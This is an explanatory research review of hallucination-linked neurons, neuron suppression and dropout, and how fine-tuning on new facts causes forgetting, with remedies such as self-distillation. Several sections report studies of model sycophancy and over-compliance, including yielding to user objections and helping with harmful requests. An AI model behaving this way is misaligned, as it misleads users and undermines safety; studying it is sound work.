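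Their results give little support to that expectation. In their study of Pythia checkpoints, the swings in hallucination scores didn't shrink as models grew, but that isn't evidence that they increase. Without retrieval, the two Llama models both gained 5 points of FactScore despite their difference in size, and it was the 8B model that lost 22 points on MMLU. Pretraining is also a different problem from continual training on a few hundred or a few thousand items. Continual training mainly risks damaging what the model already knows, while in pretraining the model has to acquire that knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary dropout during pretraining made models of up to 1.4 billion weights worse.

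A limited search up to October 2026 found no replication, independent test, public peer review or follow-up. *Portrait of Shahrad Mohammadzadeh*, a profile of the first author by Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he works, also listed no follow-up in May 2026. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper in 2025, but conference reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

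A replication would take little computing time. One pass over 2,000 items with the 8B model took the researchers about an hour, so training with normal training, Sensitivity Dropout and a fixed random mask, with five seeds each, would take about 15 hours per pass on similar hardware. The replicators could then give the 15 finished models and the original model the same medical and general questions, none of them from the training data, and count right, wrong and declined answers.

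## Are there neurons that cause hallucinations in every domain?

Dropping a few chosen units can substantially reduce hallucinations only if those units cause many of them. The main evidence that such units exist comes from work on H-neurons, a tiny share of a model's neurons whose activity predicts that an answer is false. In later studies, these neurons also predicted errors on questions like the ones used to find them, but did so much less well on other kinds of task. Switching the neurons off has also done little to make answers truer.

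Nearly all of these studies change neuron activity in a trained model while it answers, without training it further. They therefore test the assumption behind targeted dropout, but not its effect as a training method. They also study neurons in the feed-forward layers, whereas Mohammadzadeh and colleagues drop embedding indices.

### How a classifier picks out H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, put questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, to six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They sampled ten answers to each question, then kept 1,000 questions that a model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining to answer. This leaves out questions that a model gets right only some of the time, so it misses many of the confabulations that Sensitivity Dropout is meant to reduce.

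A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of one vector from each of its neurons. Gao and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution as the length of its own vector divided by the length of the sum:

contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

If a neuron's vector is (0.3, 0.4) and the layer's output is (3, 4), the neuron's contribution is the ratio of their lengths, 0.5/5 = 0.1. This contribution was averaged over the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The capital is Paris", and separately over the other tokens.

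A logistic regression was then trained to recognise the answer tokens of false answers. It multiplies each neuron's contribution by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ·Σ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j. This added term, the L1 penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive weights, so more activity from them raises the predicted probability that the answer is false. They make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of a model's neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about nine out of 458,752.

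Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On new TriviaQA questions, classifiers using H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, while those using the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time. On biomedical questions, the ranges were 66% to 76% for H-neurons and 53% to 67% for random ones.

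The results were less consistent on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The classifiers for five models scored between 72% and 97%, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than guessing. For Mistral 7B, a classifier using random neurons scored 81%. The right response to such a question is to decline, so a classifier may only need to tell an attempted answer from a refusal.

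Information about errors seems to be spread across much of the network, so nine selected neurons can beat nine random ones without holding most of it. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ranked neurons by how differently they behaved just before true and false answers, then compared roughly the top 4,000 with equally large random sets. The random sets predicted errors slightly better in all three models tested, with average AUROCs of 0.829 against 0.825 for Mistral, 0.753 against 0.738 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.753 for Llama. Selection helped most when the classifier could use only a handful of neurons, which suggests that a small selected set is just a compact way to read the information.

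### Turning the neurons up and down

A neuron's activity may predict a false answer because the neuron helps produce it. Or the neuron may only respond to something that makes errors likely, such as an unfamiliar name, in which case switching it off won't change the answer.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. They measured over-compliance, the tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, in four ways: whether a model accepts a false premise, follows false information in a supplied text, abandons a right answer when the user objects, and helps with harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, and rose faster in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones, but the rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, giving in to objections increased and then decreased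 as the factor grew.

This is evidence that the neurons affect behaviour, although Gao and colleagues don't describe scaling random neurons for comparison. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because none of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to plain factual questions. In the test with a misleading text, a model that rejects the text's false claim is more truthful about the world but departs from its source, which is hallucination in one sense of the word.

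The choice of neurons also depended on their effects, because Gao and colleagues set λ partly by how well a model still did on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that the model can do without. They conclude that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control", and that it is difficult to reduce hallucinations while keeping the model useful.

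### Evidence that they arise in pretraining

If H-neurons form in pretraining, a change made only during fine-tuning may come too late to prevent them. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on the finished models to the corresponding base models, which had only been pretrained. The AUROC was clearly above chance for all six models on three sets of questions, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA.

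They also measured how much later training had changed each neuron's input and output weights, using one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new weights. They ranked the neurons from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least, so a typical neuron would rank 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small, which means that later training changed them less than it changed nearly all other neurons. The averages for the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, so in some of these models the H-neurons may have changed only slightly less than other neurons.

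The result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining by itself produces errors. But it only shows that the predictive signal is present by the end of pretraining. Gao and colleagues didn't follow the neurons through earlier checkpoints, so they can't tell when the signal appears or whether it rises and falls with the error rate.

### Other domains, or other kinds of task?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection separately in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They tested every classifier on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains were the same and 0.563 when they differed, a significant loss (p < 0.001) that occurred in all five models. This table gives the averages for classifiers trained on each domain itself and for those trained on general knowledge:

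| Domain | Task | Trained on the same domain | Trained on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a quiz question freely | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Choose one of five legal holdings | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance | Label a sentence's sentiment, three options | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Choose one of four answers | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Morality | Judge an action, two options | 0.846 | 0.634 |
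| Code | Say whether code is vulnerable, two options | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. But their domains differ in task as well as subject, and only the general-knowledge questions require the model to state a fact in its own words. They also define hallucination much more broadly than usual, counting any wrong choice, including a wrong label for the sentiment of a sentence.

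When the options are fixed, a classifier can also predict errors by recognising which option the model is choosing. Suppose 50 of 100 actions are immoral, and a model labels all 50 as immoral, along with 20 acceptable ones. All 20 of its errors are "immoral" answers, so a classifier that only recognised that answer would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.69, but would be useless on legal questions.

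This might also explain why some classifiers did worse than chance in a new domain. One trained on code scored 0.210 on 66 moral questions with Nemotron, a model with 4 billion weights. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons signal errors in one domain and right answers in another. They attribute the unusually good transfer between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722, to similar reasoning in the two domains. But these are also the only two domains where the model picks from four or five written answers.

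Classifiers transfer better when the subject changes but the task stays the same. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on three sets of free-answer questions: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, which contains general questions from the web. For Gemma, a classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than its 0.811 on TriviaQA. The reverse transfer was much weaker, at 0.626, but all six transfers between the three sets were better than chance.

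Unlike Gao and colleagues, they label a refusal as a wrong answer. Some of the neurons they selected may therefore predict that the model will decline to answer, which is almost the opposite of hallucinating.

### Does switching them off make answers truer?

Vaddi and Vaddi changed the activity of the selected neurons in three of their models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate within a domain by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.316). If the three models gave 3,600 answers in total, that is a net change of about seven answers. Tripling the neurons' activity had no significant effect either, and scaling random neurons changed almost nothing.

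The result is unlikely to be non-significant just because the test was too small. If the researchers compared 18 pairs of rates, one for each model in each domain, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of zeroing the neurons would run from roughly −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points. So even a one-point average reduction in wrong answers would be hard to reconcile with their data.

Cavus and colleagues found that switching off the neurons significantly reduced accuracy. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2% with nine neurons switched off (p < 0.001), and MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with seven switched off (p = 0.026). They take this as confirmation that the neurons have a larger causal effect than random neurons from the same layers.

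The p-values compare suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, and the comparison with random neurons is less convincing. Suppressing random neurons left Gemma at 48.2%, only one point (five questions out of 500) above the result for the selected ones. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing the selected ones lowered it by half as much. Doubling the selected neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models. If these neurons mainly produced false answers, doubling their activity and suppressing it should have opposite effects, whereas general damage to the model could lower accuracy in both cases. Cavus and colleagues say they did not test for general damage.

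| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Six, 4 to 70 billion weights | Three, 3 to 8 billion weights | Two, 4 billion weights |
| Neurons changed | 0.001% to 0.035% | Under 0.1%, chosen for each domain | Nine and seven |
| Behaviour measured | Over-compliance | Wrong answers, mostly from fixed options | Right answers to open questions |
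| Effect of switching them off | Compliance generally fell | No significant change | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points |

The three results can all be right. The number of neurons could explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues' share for Gemma 3 4B comes to about 35 neurons, roughly four times as many as Cavus and colleagues switched off. Larger models may also respond less, as Gao and colleagues found.

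The behaviour measured probably matters more. If the neurons affect how readily a model answers rather than what it knows, switching them off would make it decline more often, which would lower over-compliance. This change would hardly show in Vaddi and Vaddi's tests, because most of them ask for one of a few fixed options. Cavus and colleagues' tests count a refusal as wrong, so measured accuracy would fall even if the model also made fewer false statements. Separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers would show whether this happened, but none of the three studies reports them for its interventions.

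### Correlated neurons

Cavus and colleagues found no neuron that the classifier selected on all three sets of questions. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. The three sets may still share neurons, because the selection is unstable even on the same questions. When they resampled the TriviaQA data and selected again, the overlap was equivalent to two groups of ten neurons sharing about six, which is not much more than the four that TriviaQA shared with BioASQ.

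The instability is a known weakness of L1 penalties. Suppose two neurons always have almost the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. It could use weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, which gives 2 in every case, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, which gives 4, 2 and 4, so it favours dividing the weight equally between them.

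In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons were among them.

This matters more for dropout than for detection. A detector can use any member of a correlated group, but dropping one member leaves the others in place. Suppose ten neurons push a model equally towards a false answer and the classifier picks one of them. Dropping that neuron removes a tenth of the push. If giving the false answer lowers the loss on the training text, the optimiser can restore the full push by making the other nine neurons about 11% stronger.

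Dropping the whole group would prevent that, but would also remove whatever else those neurons do. Correlated neurons also don't necessarily have the same effect, since each adds a different vector to the layer's output. Cavus and colleagues propose, but haven't yet tried, suppressing correlated neurons as a further control, which would show whether the selected ones are special.

### Invented citations

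A narrower kind of error, such as a made-up citation, might have a more specific cause. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 references from memory on topics in computer science, then checked each part of every reference against a database and the web. The models got author names wrong more often than any other part. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than about 13% of them.

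They searched Qwen2.5-32B for the neurons involved, separately for each part of a reference. Their method deals with some of the problems that Cavus and colleagues raise. It combines L1 and L2 penalties, repeats the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and keeps only neurons that appear in more than 60% of the runs. They found between 30 and 224 neurons for each part, out of 1.77 million. The table gives the percentage of references in which each part was right. A DOI is a paper's identification code.

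| Part | Neurons | No change | Its neurons off | Random neurons off | Its neurons at four times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

The gains for titles and authors are the most encouraging sign in these studies that switching off neurons can make answers more accurate. But each condition had only about 100 references. If the samples were independent, the difference between two such percentages would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, about the size of each gain. Accuracy fell for years and venues. Over all five parts, suppressing the selected neurons worked better than suppressing random ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).

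It's also surprising that switching off so few random neurons lowered the score on titles by 16 points, because switching off random neurons made no difference in Vaddi and Vaddi's tests. Switching off the selected neurons looks better when compared with this control than with the unchanged model.

Amplification had a larger effect, but the effect was not always specific. With the title neurons at four times their normal activity, the model got no authors right and only 2.4% of DOIs. It still produced references in the required format, but a failure this broad looks more like general damage than a fault in recalling titles.

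Even within this one task, the internal signals of hallucination differ between parts of the answer, such as the author and the title. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal vectors to detect hallucinations in one part. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A method that targets the neurons behind invented authors might therefore not reduce invented titles.

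### Changing such neurons during training

A search found no study that suppressed neurons linked to hallucination during training and then counted false statements. The closest work on neurons is about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) selected about 3% of the neurons in two Gemma 2 models and fine-tuned only those. This is nearly the opposite of dropout, because the chosen neurons stay active and are the only ones updated.

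In the model with 2 billion weights, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. Each question had two options, so random choices would also give 50%. Neurons chosen by a simpler method gave similar results (50%, 54% and 86%), so the exact choice of neurons may not have mattered much.

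Suppressing neurons during training could have the opposite of the intended effect. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) explains why, using a simple approximation for adding a fixed pattern of activity during training. Let p = σ(z + κβ) be the probability of the behaviour in the training text, where σ is the logistic function, z is the model's learned tendency and κβ is the push from the added activity. With the usual loss, the pressure to increase z is 1 − p. With z at 0 and no push, this is 0.5. A push of +2 towards the behaviour lowers it to 0.12, because the model already predicts the text well, while a push of −2 raises it to 0.88.

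A model trained with the positive push may therefore have learned less of the behaviour by the time the push is removed, and one trained with the negative push may have learned more. If H-neurons do promote confident answers, dropping them while training on text full of confident answers resembles the negative push. Training would put more pressure on other neurons to promote confident answers, and the model's tendency to give them could be stronger than before once the H-neurons were restored.

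In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the positive push on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on data that encourages hallucination while adding a direction associated with hallucination, then removed the direction for testing. The direction is a pattern across many coordinates, not a set of neurons. At the strongest setting, the models' hallucination scores were still 70% to 95%, compared with at least 89% after the same fine-tuning without the push.

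The method had a much larger effect on how the models responded to harmful requests. The share of attacks that succeeded on one safety test fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so much of the fall may come from the method undoing that damage.

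## Why does fine-tuning on new facts cause hallucinations, and what prevents it?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The damage seems to depend more on how closely the new facts resemble old ones in the model's internal representations than on particular neurons. Developers can avoid most of the damage by leaving out the new facts or freezing the weights that would store them. If the model has to learn the new facts, the best-tested remedy is self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities.

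### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Several researchers had suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't hold would teach it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea. They put questions built from Wikidata, such as where a person was born, to PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

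| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The question "What is the capital of Toledo District in Belize?", for instance, is MaybeKnown because the model's most probable answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is right, and sometimes Belmopan.

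Next they fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown questions in each set. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. A fine-tuned model that scores lower than another must therefore have lost more of those facts, or more of its ability to recall them.

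The model learned the known facts faster than the unknown ones. When half the training set was Unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point, after five to ten passes. By then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole set, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. When every training fact was Unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown test questions.

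A simple equation fits these results fairly well, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

Two remedies are to stop training early, before the model has learned many unknown facts, and to filter out the Unknown questions. At the best stopping point filtering made almost no difference, but after 50 passes through the training data it prevented most of the fall in accuracy. Early stopping requires no extra work, though Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when training covers many tasks with different best stopping points. Filtering takes a lot of computation, since sorting their data required more than 15 million model answers.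 They also tried relabelling the Unknown questions with "I don't know" to train the model to abstain.

Training only on MaybeKnown questions gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% for the strictest filter, which kept only HighlyKnown ones. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% and 60.1% respectively. So a developer who keeps only the facts a model already answers reliably may make it worse at answering questions about the rest.

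The harm also spread to kinds of fact that were absent from the training set, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on these, compared with −8.3 on the kinds of fact in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without basis, but they tested only one model, and later experiments suggest a different explanation.

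### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, rebuilt the experiment with Qwen 2.5, mostly using the version with 1.5 billion weights. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown questions. The questions cover four relations, such as which country a place is in.

In the first pass or two, the model learned to answer in the right format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78.0%. When the researchers left out the new facts, held-out accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the fine-tuning did no harm by itself. The mixed training set contained 8,000 known facts throughout, so rehearsing some old facts wasn't enough to protect the others.

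For self-distillation, the researchers first trained the model for one pass on the known facts alone. They saved a frozen copy as the teacher and trained the original, the student, on all 16,000 questions with this loss:

L = L(task) + λ·τ²·KL(teacher ‖ student)

L(task) is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the student to give the answer in the training set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the tokens of the training examples. If the teacher gives each possible next token a probability q and the student gives it p, the divergence is Σ q·log(q/p), which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives Italy 0.9 and Greece 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23.

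The weight λ was 1 and the temperature τ was 0.5. This temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a teacher's probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. The penalty therefore concentrates on the answers the teacher favours. The factor τ² roughly offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the updates.

With this loss, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the 93% peak. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under standard fine-tuning. Training on known facts alone still left held-out accuracy 5 points higher.

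A copy of the model from before any fine-tuning was the worst teacher, probably because it hadn't learned the question format and made it harder for the student to learn it. Copies from later than the first pass had already begun to lose facts. Raising the weight λ to 1.5 reduced forgetting further but made the new facts take many more passes to learn.

A student can learn new facts even though the loss penalises it for disagreeing with a teacher that hasn't learned them. Suppose that only two answers are possible and the teacher gives the wrong one a probability of 1. With λ at 1 and τ at 0.5, the total loss is lowest when the student gives the new answer a probability of about 0.63. A test that uses the most probable answer would then mark the student right. But a system that samples its answers would still give the old one more than a third of the time, so self-distillation would have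 turned a consistent error into a confabulation.

### Freezing the weights that store facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether freezing some of a model's weights would let a developer teach it only a format or style, without new facts. When they updated only the attention layers, the model got 94.6% of the known training questions right and kept 93.1% of the held-out facts, but learned only 1.0% of the new ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same results as updating everything (94.1% of the new facts learned and 78.2% of the held-out facts kept). This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues, who also traced the damage to the feed-forward layers.

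Attention layers don't seem to be special, though, because the model generally lost more old facts as it learned more new ones, whichever weights the researchers updated. Within the feed-forward layers, updating only the output weights taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%, while updating only the input weights taught it 24.2% and left accuracy at 88.3%.

It's less clear that freezing works in larger models. In an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Kaplan and colleagues write that updating all the attention weights didn't prevent forgetting, but updating only one part of them did. However, the results they refer to are for the 1.5-billion-weight model, where updating all the attention weights worked best. A developer should therefore test this method on held-out facts before using it on a larger model.

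### Why limiting weight changes works less well

Self-distillation limits changes in the model's outputs. Kaplan and colleagues tried four older methods that instead limit changes in the weights. Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero. A movement penalty adds to the loss the squared distance between the current weights and an earlier copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same, but penalises movement more in weights that more strongly affect the model's predictions on old data. Low-rank adapters confine the change to small extra matrices.

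| Method, at its best setting | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Movement penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Low-rank adapters | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Strengthening the EWC penalty didn't close the gap. A much higher weight raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC was also at a disadvantage because it needs the data from which the model learned the old facts. The researchers didn't have Qwen's pretraining data, so they used a sample of known questions instead.

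A penalty on weight movement depends only on how far the weights move, not on which answers change. Suppose two updates are the same size, and both teach the model that an invented city is in Greece. One affects only that city, while the other also makes Greece more likely for every real city with a similar name. The movement penalty is the same for both. Self-distillation acts on the model's output probabilities, so it can resist the shift towards Greece for the real cities while leaving the weights free to change in ways that don't affect the model's answers.

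The penalty covers only the training examples, and Milan isn't one of them. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it protects Milan anyway, because the model represents real and invented cities in similar ways, so restraining its outputs for the invented cities also restrains them for the real ones.

Another experiment supports the idea that particular answers matter. The researchers applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. When these were the teacher's most probable tokens, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 3 points. When they were random tokens, it fell by about 10 points, as much as under standard fine-tuning. Both versions used the same number of tokens, so the penalty must work by preserving the teacher's ranking of the plausible answers.

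### Invented cities and random identifiers

There are at least three possible reasons why learning new facts makes a model less accurate about old ones. The model might learn to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact, as Gekhman and colleagues suggested. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts overwrite old ones. Or the new facts might interfere only with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

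To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. In half of the sets, the place names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other half, the places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in every set.

Fine-tuning on a million facts with invented place names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points. With identifiers in place of the names, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, even at a million facts. If the model had run out of capacity, the identifiers should have lowered accuracy as much as the names did. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or codes made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with place names and by about 4 with identifiers.

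They also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of these places were to those of real cities. They then trained a separate copy of the model on 10,000 facts from each set:

| Place names | Average similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
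|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses rank in the same order as the similarities, which is good evidence for interference. The researchers also measured how much the representations of held-out places changed during training. The change levelled off at about 5% with identifiers and reached about 11% with invented names, but it stayed near 5% when invented names were combined with self-distillation.

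The habit explanation isn't completely ruled out. A model could learn to guess a country whenever it sees something that looks like a place name, and a habit learned from strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not carry over to Milan. If so, more realistic names should do more damage. The habit explanation would need something more to explain why wrong answers leaned towards the countries of similar invented places, but the reported accuracies don't show whether they did. Interference between place names also doesn't obviously explain why Gekhman and colleagues' model got worse at naming founders and authors. Training a model on the invented places and testing it on held-out facts about books or companies would help to decide between the two explanations.

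### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a vector k(x), called its key, and each answer y has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix that stores facts by adding together one term for each of them:

W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

To answer a question about a subject x, the model computes a score for every possible answer y, s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x), and picks the answer with the highest score. If the keys k(x) of two subjects point in similar directions, looking up one also retrieves part of what is stored for the other.

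Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For Milan, the score of any answer y therefore changes by

η · ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ · ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, is the only part that depends on Milan.

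Suppose the model initially assigns Bergadena a probability of 0.6 for Italy, 0.3 for Spain and 0.1 for Greece. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the answer vectors have length 1 and be at right angles, and let η be 0.1. If the overlap is 0.7, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063, and the score of Italy falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042. Italy's lead over Greece therefore shrinks by 0.105. If that lead started at 0.4, four such facts are enough to change the model's answer for Milan to Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, the lead would shrink by only 0.0075 per fact, and it would take 54 facts to change the answer.

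In practice the new facts push Milan towards many different countries, and the pushes partly cancel. Their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the chance of forgetting a fact rises with η√(S/d)/m, where d is the number of dimensions of the keys and m is the lead that the right answer had before fine-tuning. Facts the model is less certain of should therefore be easier to forget, which matches the results. Under standard fine-tuning, accuracy fell from its original level by about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions and 13 points on HighlyKnown ones.

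The formula predicts forgetting less well if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. The identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so for a million of them S would be at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, S can't be more than 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The million identifiers should therefore have caused much more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. One possible reason is that all the representations share a large component unrelated to recalling facts, which raises every similarity. Removing it might bring the identifiers' overlap close to zero. The researchers describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. It does that well for the four sets of equal size.

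### Other models and ordinary instructions

The main result held in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Held-out accuracy was 85% to 86% after standard fine-tuning, about 95% after self-distillation, and 95% to 97% after training on known facts alone. However, all three models answered the same kind of short question, and none was a reasoning model.

For a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and responses. They used another model to find examples that contained facts, wrote questions about those facts, and tested the fine-tuned model on the 229 that were HighlyKnown and held out. They report that accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below when they updated only the attention layers.

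These figures make the difference look clearer than it is. All three drops are measured from the same peak of 86.9%, which only standard fine-tuning reached, after its third pass. Compared with its own starting point, standard fine-tuning lost 2.6 points, while self-distillation gained 3.1 and attention-only training gained 4.3. The final gap between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation was 5.7 points, or 13 questions. Stopping standard fine-tuning after three passes would have produced the most accurate model in the experiment, although that peak may be partly luck because there were so few questions.

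The methods at least preserved the benefits of the training. On AlpacaEval, the model scored about 39% before training, 50.5% after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. The automated judge scored only 200 responses per model, and the unchanged model's score varied by 2 points between runs, so only the improvement over the original model is clear.

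### How much truth does this preserve?

Kaplan and colleagues count only lost facts as hallucinations, and most of their results also leave out facts that the model knew less well. An appendix gives approximate accuracies for the other categories, which allow an estimate of the effect on all held-out questions. The estimate below assumes that the model never gets an Unknown question right.

| Category | Share of questions | Before | Standard | Self-distillation | Known facts only |
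|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 46.6% | 93% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| MaybeKnown | 32.4% | 64% | 43% | 58% | 60% |
| WeaklyKnown | 5.3% | 16% | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Unknown | 15.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 52% | 62% | 64% |

Self-distillation avoids most of the damage that standard fine-tuning does, but the model still gets slightly fewer of these questions right than it did before. It makes the model more truthful by teaching it the new facts, and doesn't help with facts that the model never learned and that aren't in the fine-tuning data. In the estimate, training only on known facts also reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions by about two-thirds. There are too few of these questions to affect the total much here, but they might matter more on obscure subjects.

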